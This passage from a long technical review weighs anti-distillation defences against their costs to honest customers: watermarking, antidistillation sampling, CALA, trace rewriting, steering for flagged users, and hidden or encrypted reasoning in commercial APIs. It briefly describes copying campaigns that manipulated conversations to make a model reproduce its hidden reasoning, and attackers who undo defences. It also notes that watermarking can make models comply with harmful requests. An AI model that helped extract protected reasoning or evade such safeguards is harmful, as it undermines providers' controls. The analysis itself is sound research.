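Larger general-purpose models were less affected. Llama-3.1-70B kept its accuracy under all five schemes, although the strongest settings nearly doubled its share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. Rieff and colleagues also found that perplexity rose steadily with watermark strength on every model but did not track the loss of accuracy or damage to reasoning. Earlier papers often used perplexity as evidence that a watermark was harmless.

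How much SynthID-Text reduced text quality depended strongly on its setting. Quality stayed at the level of unmarked text until the detector caught about 90% of marked answers. Making the watermark more reliable than that lowered quality. These results don't contradict Google's, which concern the weaker version.

### Reasoning traces

A provider can watermark both a model's reasoning trace and its final answer, or just the answer. Rieff and colleagues compared the two approaches on four reasoning models, using the green-list method at δ = 1, 3 and 5. Watermarking the trace made the reasoning less efficient and its terminology less precise, though the models still mostly chose the right option. In one watermarked trace, the model went back and forth over whether a patient's calcium level was normal, which the unwatermarked version had stated once.

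At δ = 5, marking both the trace and the final answer made the total output 36 to 69% longer. A customer who pays per token would pay for the repetition and wait longer for the answer. When only the final answer was marked, output length and every quality score stayed at the unmarked model's level. Since readers usually see only the final answer, the provider loses little by leaving the trace unmarked.

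### Refusals

A watermark can also change which requests a model refuses. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* tested seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and found that some watermarked models complied with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and some refused harmless ones.

An overall refusal rate can miss this because the two shifts can cancel out, just as new and corrected errors can cancel out in a classifier's accuracy. A refusal often depends on the first few words of the response, so changing one token there can determine the rest. Rieff and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in medical answers, where a change when the model commits to an interpretation redirects everything after it.

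### Why predictable text forces a choice

A watermark can only be detected through choices that the key influenced, and predictable text offers few of them. One tournament round shows how quickly the signal disappears. If both candidates are the same token, which happens with probability Σpₖ², the winner's average score is 0.5, as in unmarked text. If they differ, the average is 0.75, since the winner scores 0 only if both do. The expected score is therefore

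0.5 + ¼(1 − Σpₖ²).

For the four weather words, the excess over 0.5 is 0.175, so a detector that uses this one round would need about 130 such tokens to reach z = 4. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and another has the remaining 0.001, the excess is 0.0005, and the detector would need about 16 million tokens. More rounds reduce both numbers but don't create choices that the model never had. Real programs do contain some freer tokens, such as variable names, but many programs are so short that these tokens add little to z. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, fewer than one in 100 of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens.

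The provider could strengthen the signal by making the model choose the favoured token more often than its own probabilities imply. In the weather forecast, that means writing "warm" where the model had given "sunny" a higher probability. In a program or a drug name, replacing the expected token usually introduces an error.

Short factual answers are also hard to watermark because they contain so few tokens. With γ = 0.5, an answer of 16 tokens reaches z = 4 only if all 16 are green, so the provider would have to forbid red tokens, even when the correct name or date is red. *DualGuard* (2025), which proposes another text watermark, tested it on four tasks that included answers of at most 16 tokens and code completions of at most 64. Scores fell by about 0.43% on average. The detector caught 97% of marked texts but also flagged about 18% of unmarked ones, far too many to justify accusing a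 student or an author.

The favourable quality results for SynthID-Text come with weak detection. In the prose test by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector caught 39% of 200-token passages and 56 to 59% of 400-token passages, with a 1% false alarm rate. Google's trained detector would probably do better than the simple mean score they used. Rieff and colleagues required 99% detection, which earlier researchers considered necessary for regulatory use, and found that quality suffered at that level. A provider therefore can't claim both the quality of the weaker setting and the reliability of the stronger one for the same service.

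Providers can also leave predictable tokens unmarked, which protects code and drug names but makes the text that contains them harder to identify. According to Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic says that code carries less of its watermark, but no provider has disclosed whether it skips predictable tokens or how much of its output goes unmarked as a result. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger and more advanced models, so the unmarked share may grow as models improve.

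## Antidistillation sampling, reasoning text that is hard to learn from

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes how a language model samples its tokens so that the text is poor training material for other models. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed it in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) for models that show users their reasoning traces. A student model trained on these traces can learn how to break a problem into steps, which is more useful to someone copying the model than the answer alone. Companies can hide or summarise the traces to make copying harder, whereas ADS still shows them to users in an altered form.

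Savani and colleagues wanted antidistillation sampling (ADS) to make a student model trained on the altered traces do worse on a chosen task, while keeping the altered text probable under the original model. ADS doesn't distinguish attackers from honest customers, so every user gets the altered text.

### How ADS scores each token

The owner doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so ADS uses a proxy student instead. The owner also chooses a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does on the task they want to protect, for example on a large set of worked maths problems.

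Suppose the teacher might write token k next. If the proxy trained on that token for one small step of size η, its weights would move from θ to

θ⁺ = θ + η∇log p(k; θ),

where p(k; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to k after the text so far. The effect on the task is

Δ(k) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ).

When Δ(k) is positive, training the proxy on token k makes it worse at the task, so ADS makes the teacher more likely to generate that token.

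Calculating Δ directly would take a separate gradient and a separate test on the whole set of problems for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. For a very small step, Δ(k)/η is the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(k; θ). The same product is the rate at which log p(k; θ) changes when the proxy's weights move along g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The owner therefore computes g once, stores a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, and approximates the score by

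Δ̂(k) = [log p(k; θ + εg) − log p(k; θ)] / ε.

One run of each copy gives the scores of all tokens at once. In effect, ADS favours the tokens that a slightly worse version of the proxy finds more likely than the proxy itself does. The teacher then draws its next token from

p̃(k) ∝ exp(log p_T(k)/τ + λΔ̂(k)),

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling.

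For example, suppose the teacher gives "So" a probability of 0.60, "Now" 0.30 and "Wait" 0.10, with τ = 1, and λΔ̂ is −0.5, 0 and 1.5 for the three words. ADS multiplies the probabilities by 0.61, 1 and 4.48, then rescales them to 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40. "Wait" is now the most likely word, and its probability rises to 0.79 if the owner doubles λ.

The green-list watermark also adds a bonus to certain tokens, but its bonus has a fixed size. ADS has no such cap, and no equivalent of the budget ε that limits the change to each answer in prediction poisoning. A token that the teacher gives a one-in-a-million chance becomes a serious candidate once λΔ̂ reaches 14, because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. This helps explain why nonsense words appear in the text at high settings. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that ADS changes the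 teacher's preferred token more often where the teacher is uncertain. They also report that once the model starts repeating a meaningless word, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, often until the answer reaches its maximum length.

### Teacher and student accuracy on GSM8K

Savani and colleagues tested ADS on GSM8K, which contains school maths word problems, and on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Because the proxy and student come from different companies, the experiment tests whether the damage carries over to a student the owner didn't anticipate.

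Savani and colleagues compared ADS with raising the teacher's temperature, which makes all its text more random and so worse to learn from. Each method gives a curve of teacher accuracy against student accuracy. On GSM8K, raising the temperature pushed the student below its pre-distillation score only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. ADS achieved the same with the teacher at 70%. They also shuffled the ADS scores among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, to check that the direction of the changes matters and not just their size.

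ADS is clearly more efficient than random noise. The paper's abstract also says it preserves the model's practical utility, but the baseline for that claim is an unprotected teacher that gets about 90% of these problems right.

The published example traces give a better idea of what users would see than the accuracy score does, since both traces below count as successes. With the teacher at 82.0% overall accuracy, a trace about saving for a wallet reads almost normally, except that the model starts to subtract from 1,000 instead of 100 and makes a stray remark about "Stingy Betty". With the teacher at 70.8%, a trace about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" several times over, then the model apologises that it isn't designed to help with painting charges before solving the problem correctly.

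### Would users accept a teacher at 70%?

Libon and colleagues use "high-utility regime" to mean that the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K, which allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points. With the teacher at 70%, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the attacker simply collected each trace once and trained on it.

A customer who submits 1,000 problems would get about 300 wrong answers instead of 100, and few users would call that preserved utility. Even DAWN's loss of less than half a point seemed too much for medical use.

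A cheaper model could also replace the service at that level. In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran ADS on the same teacher at a setting that reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 90.74% to 71.71%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the teacher's clean traces, reached 74.19%. The protected service was therefore less accurate than a clone about a fifth of its size, the kind the defence is supposed to prevent. ADS would have held that student to 38.88%, but customers who care about accuracy would have little reason to keep using the protected service.

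Customers can also ask again if an answer is wrong. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, a correct answer would take 1.43 attempts on average, compared with 1.11 at 90%. In practice, failures cluster on particular problems. In the high-utility regime, the teacher solved just over 90% of problems within 16 attempts, but only 67% at a stronger setting. Asking again also only helps users who can recognise a wrong answer, such as programmers with a set of tests.

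The accuracy figures also make the defence look better than it is, because they rely on answer forcing. Savani and colleagues used this method to score models consistently, and later papers adopted it. When the reasoning trace ends, the test software appends the words "Final Answer" and the model fills in the result. A trace that degenerates into repetition can therefore still be scored as correct, but a customer would see that answer only if the live service also used answer forcing.

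### Correct answers with damaged reasoning

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the traces in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. They found that ADS often kept the right final answer while the reasoning before it became incoherent, filled with meaningless fragments or switched to another language when the question was in English. In one trace about milk production, the word "piston" interrupts correct arithmetic and then repeats about 300 times. In another, a correct calculation about jelly cups ends in about 900 repetitions of Chinese characters, followed by the right price. They call this "anti-distillation hacking" because the model passes the accuracy test with reasoning that doesn't serve the reader.

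To measure the damage, GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of 100 traces per setting from 1 to 100, without regard to correctness. A trace with any foreign-language text scores below 25, so a moderate average can come from a mix of clean and ruined traces. If clean traces score about 97 and ruined ones about 12, an average of 64.5 means that nearly four in ten are ruined.

The table gives means over three runs on GSM8K, with the same teacher and student models as the original test. CALA is the defence Dao and colleagues propose. The student's accuracy was 43.5% before distillation.

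| Defence | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97.3 |
| ADS, weakest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| ADS, second | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88.5 |
| ADS, third | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
| ADS, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |
| CALA, weakest | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 |
| CALA, second | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94.1 |
| CALA, third | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 |
| CALA, strongest | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 |

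With ADS, fluency falls much faster than accuracy. At the third setting, the teacher has lost about ten points of accuracy but a third of its fluency score.

Dao and colleagues also checked 100 traces by hand, 50 from each defence on the same 50 problems, with the teacher's accuracy at about 79%. They counted a trace as valid only if every step was right, the answer followed from the steps and nothing essential was missing. With ADS, 40 answers were correct, but the reasoning behind nine of them failed the check. With CALA, 42 were correct and six of those failed. As Dao and colleagues say, the difference could easily be chance. Without traces from the unprotected teacher, the check also can't show how much of the bad reasoning the defences caused. The result still resembles the medical tests of text watermarks, where correct answers also came with flawed explanations.

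How much this matters depends on why a customer wants the trace. It doesn't affect a program that only extracts the final number, but it makes the trace mostly useless to a student who wants to learn the method or an accountant who has to check the calculation before signing it.

### An adapter trained in advance

CALA moves the work from the moment of answering to an earlier training stage. The owner leaves the teacher unchanged and adds a small network, the adapter, which reads the teacher's last internal state h and adds a correction A(h) to the score of every token:

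z = z₀ + δA(h).

Here z₀ holds the teacher's original scores, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the alteration. The owner can change δ at any time without retraining, and could set it to zero for a trusted customer. Otherwise every user gets the altered text.

To train the adapter, the owner simulates one update that makes a proxy student worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, mostly where that proxy's predictions are uncertain. Training compares the two only on the proxy's 50 most likely tokens, which is meant to keep out the nonsense words that ADS produces. A second loss keeps the output close to the teacher's original predictions at the final layer and a middle one.

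These two aims sometimes pull the adapter in opposite directions. If g_u is the gradient for usefulness and g_a the gradient for protection, each update follows g_u + λg_a, where

λ = max(0, κ − ⟨g_u, g_a⟩ / ‖g_a‖²).

λ shrinks when the two gradients agree, because the step towards usefulness already adds protection, and grows when they conflict. The constant κ sets the minimum progress towards protection in each step. Without this rule, the student's accuracy was about eight points higher at a similar teacher accuracy.

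The table supports the claim that CALA writes more fluent text than ADS. It gives much less support to the claim in the paper's summary that CALA substantially reduces imitation while keeping the teacher's performance near its original level. The weakest setting leaves the teacher intact, but the student scored only 1.5 points lower than with no defence, which is less than the variation between runs. The student trained on weakly protected ADS traces did better than the one trained on unprotected traces, so CALA's lead over ADS overstates its protection. In single runs, the weakest setting lowered the student's score by 0.6 points on MATH and 0.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

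At stronger settings, users lose about as much accuracy as the attacker. The third CALA setting lowered the teacher's accuracy by 9.4 points and the student's by 9.8. An attacker still gained by copying until the teacher had dropped to about 68%, because the student remained better than an untrained one. With a different student, Qwen2.5-3B, the strongest setting left the student at 67.7%, above the protected teacher's 65.1%. That result would count as a failure on the curve that Xian and colleagues proposed for classifiers.

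The strength is also hard to set. In one run at a fixed temperature, raising δ from 0.25 to 0.80 lowered the teacher's accuracy from 89.7% to 79.2%, and raising δ to just 0.85 lowered accuracy to 65.1%. CALA's text also breaks down at this strength. One published trace consists of about 1,000 blank lines and a wrong answer.

### Delay, memory and longer answers

ADS runs the proxy twice for every token, in addition to running the teacher. Dao and colleagues timed batches of 64 answers, each up to 1,024 tokens long, on one H100 graphics processor.

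| Method | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 25.8 seconds | 828.5 | 20.07 GB |
| ADS | 89.2 seconds | 465.1 | 39.28 GB |
| CALA | 31.5 seconds | 708.3 | 20.24 GB |

ADS took about 3.5 times as long per batch as the teacher alone, although its speed in tokens per second fell by less than half. If both columns describe the same runs, the rest of the delay must come from longer answers. Multiplying time by speed gives about 21,400 tokens per batch for the teacher alone and 41,500 for ADS, and the repetitive passages would explain such a difference. A customer who pays per token would then pay almost twice as much, partly for meaningless text. CALA took 22% longer than the teacher alone and produced text of about normal length.

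The proxy was almost half the size of the teacher. The relative delay would be smaller for a much larger teacher with the same proxy, but Savani and colleagues tested only a seven-billion-parameter teacher. SynthID-Text, which needs no second model, slowed generation by less than 1%.

Other researchers also change how tokens are sampled. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a product of experts, a standard way to combine models that multiplies the probabilities two or more of them give to each token and rescales the result. Because the method acts during generation and doesn't depend on who is asking, it affects the text that every user gets. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the rest stays coherent and the defence is harder to notice. If it works as intended, users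 would have less garbled text to read, but they would also find it harder to tell which parts had changed.

### Rewriting the trace after the answer

A model can also solve the problem normally and have its trace rewritten before the user sees it, so the final answer doesn't depend on distorted sampling. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instruct a second language model to make each trace less useful for training while keeping the answer and the general meaning. To improve the instruction, a third model proposes new versions, and the researchers score each one by how much it harms a set of proxy student models. The service rewrites the responses to all users' queries.

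With the best instruction, the students' accuracy fell below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and the largest reduction was 61.3%. The teacher's measured accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

We can infer little from that gain about the cost of the defence. The teacher was the same seven-billion-parameter model as before, while the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many parameters. Ma and colleagues explain that the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company that wants to protect its best model has no stronger model to correct it. A fair comparison would use the same rewriter only to correct the traces. The rewriter also has to process every response, which adds delay and computation.

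The accuracy figure also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning that users read. The method works because, as Ma and colleagues observe, language models can distinguish good reasoning from bad well enough to degrade it on request. They require the text to keep its meaning, which rules out nonsense but still allows a worse explanation.

The same technique can plant a watermark. In 10% of the traces, the rewriter inserts a statement that links a secret trigger to a chosen response, and a student trained on the traces learns the link. Across 100 trials, five test queries detected every marked student with eight billion parameters and raised no false alarms, but they detected a weaker student in only 55% of trials. One trace in ten would contain an irrelevant statement but otherwise be normal, which would burden users much less than damaged reasoning in every trace.

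*Answer-then-Edit* describes a more elaborate form of rewriting. A small model first reduces the trace to a list of abstract steps and their dependencies. A program then merges neighbouring steps into larger blocks. The teacher turns these blocks back into prose, instructed to leave out explicit intermediate steps, loosen the order and write in a dense, formal and less transparent style. The software adds the original final answer to the end, and every user receives the edited version.

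The table compares this method with ADS and with DOGe, an earlier defence that retrains the teacher's last layer. The student is Llama-3.2-3B.

| Defence, on GSM8K | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 66.25% |
| ADS | 71.71% | 28.37% |
| DOGe | 91.81% | 61.87% |
| Answer-then-Edit | 90.74% | 19.02% |

The teacher's accuracy is unchanged by construction. (The ADS row looks better than the results of Dao and colleagues, who measured a student accuracy of 40.4% with a less accurate teacher. Different training and test settings evidently matter, so a student's score in one paper can't be set against a score in another.)

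A language model rated the edited traces at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, and traces from antidistillation sampling (ADS) 27.2% to 46.8% less natural. The rating covers coherence, plausible style, level of detail and smooth expression, but it doesn't establish whether a reader can follow or check the argument.

There is good reason to doubt that people can follow the edited traces. Li and colleagues took their editing rules from cognitive load theory, which studies why badly presented teaching material is hard to learn from. According to the theory, teachers should give complete steps in a clear order and plain language, and the editing rules do the opposite. For the wallet problem, the original trace subtracts 50, 15 and 30 from 100. An edited one might state only that contributions from relatives reduce a half-funded target to a small remainder, and then give the answer, $5.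 The sentence is fluent and true, but it doesn't show a child how to do the sum. Testing whether human readers can spot a wrong answer from the edited trace would measure this loss directly.

Part of the protection comes from giving less detail. When Li and colleagues returned only the skeleton steps, without merging them or changing the style, the student's accuracy already fell from 66.25% to 44.25%. Commercial providers that show only summaries of reasoning probably get some of this protection without deliberately writing obscurely.

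The editing roughly doubles the total processing time compared with a direct answer. On MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was still at least 1.85 times faster than ADS. The editing also can't begin until the trace is complete, so the service couldn't show users the reasoning as the model writes it.

### Altered reasoning for flagged users only

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, send altered text only to users whom a detector has flagged as malicious. Everyone else gets the original response, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy or utility for them.

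For flagged users, the method changes the teacher's style and not its choice of answer. It relies on earlier evidence that students gain much of their reasoning ability by imitating how a teacher writes. There are four styles: a stream of informal thoughts, a digression about an irrelevant problem, a false start that the model later corrects, and heavy technical jargon. The owner records the teacher's internal activations while it writes in one of these styles and while it writes normally, and the average difference gives a steering vector v̂, scaled to length one. When a flagged user asks a question, the software changes the activation x at a chosen layer to

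x + α‖x‖v̂

for each token, where α sets the strength. This is a single addition inside the existing network, with no proxy and no second round of writing, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe the overhead as minimal. They also report that the answers stay largely correct. The software switches between styles from one request to the next, which makes the change harder to recognise.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the detector exists and leave its accuracy out of scope. But how much honest users lose depends on its mistakes. If attacks are rare, honest users could receive more than half of the altered responses, as in the earlier example of Adaptive Misinformation.

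Someone flagged by mistake would be better off than under that defence, because most answers would still be right. But they would have to read through digressions and false starts, and pay for them if the service charges per token. Ngo and Chattopadhyay prefer covert alteration to refusals or bans because a ban alerts attackers, while covert alteration lets them waste money on bad data. Without an alert, an honest customer wouldn't know they had been flagged and so couldn't complain about it. They would probably conclude that the model had become worse.

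### Less protection against more capable attackers

Most of these results assume an attacker who collects each response once and trains on it unmodified. Libon and colleagues tested ADS against somewhat more capable attackers. With no more access than in the original experiment, these attackers trained students that did better than an undistilled student at every setting in the high-utility regime. With more queries, the students recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy at the milder settings. The same defence reduced student accuracy by 40% or by only a few per cent, depending on the attacker.

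CALA also lost protection when the attacker was only slightly more sophisticated. In a single run at its strongest setting, which left the teacher at 65.1% accuracy, the student's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.6%, just above the 43.5% of a student that never saw the teacher's traces. Users would lose about 25 points of accuracy, yet copying would not harm the attacker's model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments that include ADS, in which students are then trained with rewards for their own answers.

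Rewriting may resist attackers better than ADS does. Ma and colleagues tried two ways an attacker might recover the lost value, and both made the student models worse. But they chose those attempts themselves, and Libon and colleagues tested only ADS.

An owner could try to make up for the lost protection by limiting how many queries each customer may send. ADS makes that harder because honest customers who get wrong answers have to ask again. The more the defence damages the answers, the higher the owner has to set the limit, which lets an attacker collect more material. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries honest customers would need and gave the attacker the same allowance. At the stronger settings in the high-utility regime, this was enough for an almost complete recovery.

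## Removed probabilities and hidden reasoning in commercial APIs

Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting damage the reasoning text that a service sends. Most commercial providers use a simpler method and withhold part of the output from every customer. The final answers stay as good as before, so a benchmark that scores only those answers shows no loss, but customers can no longer do anything that required the withheld part.

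### Token probabilities

Early language-model APIs could return the probability of each token along with the text. Developers used these probabilities much like an image classifier's confidence scores. For example, a program that sorts customer reviews can prompt the model to answer whether a review is positive, then send the review to a human if the probability of "yes" is below 0.9. Researchers also need token probabilities to calculate the perplexity of a given text.

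When an API returned probabilities, a developer could get the exact number from a single call. A developer who receives only text can still estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the true probability is 0.9, the standard error after n calls is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), so reducing it to three percentage points takes 100 calls and reducing it to one takes 900.

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover the last layer of some production language models by combining token probabilities with logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder, with OpenAI restricting the use of the two features together.

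Such a narrow restriction has little effect on most developers. Suppose the review program had used logit bias to rule out every answer except "yes" and "no". Without the bias, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.45, "no" 0.05, and the rest to other words. The developer can divide 0.45 by the two words' total of 0.50 and get the same 0.9, as long as the API returns probabilities for both words. But Libon and colleagues report that many providers have since restricted access to the token probabilities as well, because of the extraction risk. A service that returns no probabilities resembles a classifier that returns only its top label.

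### From reasoning traces to summaries

OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since it released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and shows customers a model-written summary instead. Google showed the raw reasoning of its Gemini models until May 2025, when it switched to summaries. Developers complained that they could no longer see where a prompt had gone wrong. Anthropic has also summarised its models' reasoning since Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues. The technology news site Techzine says the reasoning of all three companies' models is now effectively a black box.

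Customers still pay for reasoning they can't read. If a model writes 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer is billed for 5,000 tokens and can't check how the model used the 4,500 or whether they were useful.

When reasoning is hidden, developers whose software runs unattended may lose money and also notice failures later. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that reasoning isn't always reliable but is often the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run longer. This is one developer's opinion on a personal blog, without measurements. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving developers a set of failed runs, half with full traces and half with summaries, and timing how long they take to find the mistake.

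### Safety, competition and speed

When OpenAI launched o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model's reasoning as reasons for hiding that reasoning from customers. Monitoring works best if the model reasons freely, without being trained to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI didn't want to show customers reasoning that hadn't had that training.

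By November 2026, OpenAI mainly emphasized the safety risks of copied models. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a copied model can acquire skills in cybersecurity or biology without the safeguards that limit their use in the original, and mentions intellectual property only in passing. Techzine puts the commercial motive first, since AI companies can recover their investments only if rivals can't cheaply reproduce their products. It also notes that in October 2024 OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its models through its API and giving them instructions.

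Libon and colleagues also cite latency as a reason to summarize reasoning, since a summary is quicker to deliver than a long trace. Latency alone would justify only making summaries the default, because a customer who wanted the full text could wait for it at no loss to the provider. Safety and competition require withholding the text from everyone, so whether the loss to customers is justified depends on how much the hidden text would have helped a copier.

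### How much hidden reasoning hinders a student

The effect of removing a model's reasoning from its output seems to vary with the task. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several defences that change a model's output, and only removing the reasoning greatly reduced the student's accuracy in mathematics, from 67.8% without a defence to 31.4%. It didn't reduce the student's ability to write code.

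The code result matters because coding is one of the main abilities copiers want. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude, and lists coding among the targets of the two largest campaigns. Those campaigns also targeted long tasks with many tool calls, where the reasoning may help a student model more than it does in an ordinary programming test.

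OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, describes an OpenAI experiment on copying cybersecurity skills. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student, one on what customers normally see (final answers, summaries and tool use) and the other on the teacher's exact reasoning. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of these skills, which is fair for well-equipped attackers. The results also suggest that someone copying a model from only its summaries and answers gets much of the benefit.

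### Prefilling and invented tools

Providers have also restricted what customers can put into a model. Prefilling lets a developer write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. A developer who needs data in a fixed format can start the answer with an opening bracket, which makes it hard for the model to begin with a polite introduction that would break the program reading the answer. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic removed prefilling starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it.

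The paper includes prefilling in its framework because prefilling gives an attacker another way to steer the model's output, but it doesn't say that Anthropic removed prefilling for that reason. Developers can instead use instructions or features that enforce an output format. These cover the most common use of prefilling but don't let a developer resume an answer mid-sentence, so the removal probably has a small effect on most programs and a larger one on a few.

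A leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed another measure. According to Libon and colleagues, the API silently adds fabricated tool definitions to the hidden instructions of some Claude Code sessions. A tool definition describes a function the model can call, such as one that reads a file. Anyone who recorded these sessions to train a student model would therefore teach it about tools that don't exist. The leaked code also summarises what the model writes between tool calls.

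Honest users receive the invented definitions too. The extra text takes up some of the model's input, and the model could in principle try to call a tool that doesn't exist. Both effects may be tiny, but a user who doesn't know about the definitions can't trace a strange failure to them. The measure became public through a leak, so customers had no chance to object before then.

### Anthropic's promise in February

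Anthropic published its accusations against the three laboratories on 23 February 2026. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and promised countermeasures that would make copying harder "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". This was a design goal for safeguards still in development, and the statement contains no measurement of what customers would lose.

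Anthropic's description of the attacks shows why it is hard to stop copying without affecting ordinary customers. The copiers averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer can easily exceed, so a cap low enough to stop them would also stop many customers. One network mixed its copying with unrelated customer requests. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Anthropic concedes that this prompt may seem harmless on its own, and the pattern is visible only across tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts.

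DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic built classifiers to detect such requests, but a maths teacher who wants to see the working asks for something similar. The company had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups. This was a modest burden on legitimate customers, and it was already in place when the promise was made.

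### New rules for editing a conversation

Hiding the reasoning required further restrictions. A model works better on a long task if it can see its earlier reasoning, so the API returns that reasoning in an encrypted form that the developer can't read, and the developer's program sends it back to the model with the next request. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, reports that the people behind one campaign manipulated the conversation until the model reproduced its own reasoning, without ever breaking the encryption.

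Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check the company introduced in response to the same problem. When a program sends back an encrypted block of reasoning, the API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before it are unchanged, and rejects the request with an error if they aren't. The check applies to Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since 31 August 2026, and to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all accounts.

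Many programs edit earlier messages for legitimate reasons. When a long conversation fills the model's input, programs commonly replace the older part with a summary. Others add reminders or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic acknowledges that these uses are legitimate and offers its own features for summarizing conversations and changing tools, both still in beta, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use them. In the meantime, developers can tell the API to discard the affected reasoning and continue. Anthropic warns, without giving a figure, that this can "significantly increase output tokens" because the model continues without its earlier thoughts.

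On some of these models, a block is also readable only from the account that created it or a linked one. A developer who switches accounts mid-task gets a slower and more expensive next response.

In return, customers get lower costs and shorter waits, because the API can reuse work it has already done when a conversation is unchanged. The account check also keeps private information in a shared transcript from leaking. People who use Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything, but developers who build their own do, including those whose products compete with Claude Code.

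### The October figures

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted, and gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

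All of these are Anthropic's own measurements. The company can only count extraction it detects, so a campaign that switched to an undetected method would look like a success for the defence. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that copiers may also have moved to other providers. The reduction is in the amount of text collected, and a student model's accuracy need not fall in proportion. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the safeguards will work against new techniques.

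Unlike the February statement, this one came with some information about downsides. Clubic reports that Anthropic admitted its filters can reject legitimate requests, and that several developers had to change their programs. The company also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. The aim is to make repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but customers blocked by mistake also pay. The charges are probably small, since a blocked request with 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million would cost 25 cents. But charging for errors removes a financial reason for the company to avoid them.

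### What 0.1% means per million requests

The Straits Times gives the false-positive rate but doesn't say what it is a share of. The number of people affected depends on that and on how the filter works. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage classifier. Anthropic had used this design before to stop people from tricking Claude into harmful answers. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a first classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate second classifier, so the first can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

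Suppose the first stage flags 5% of honest requests and the second blocks 2% of those. Together they block 0.1% of honest requests. The table shows what a 0.1% rate would mean under three interpretations, for a million requests, nearly all of them honest.

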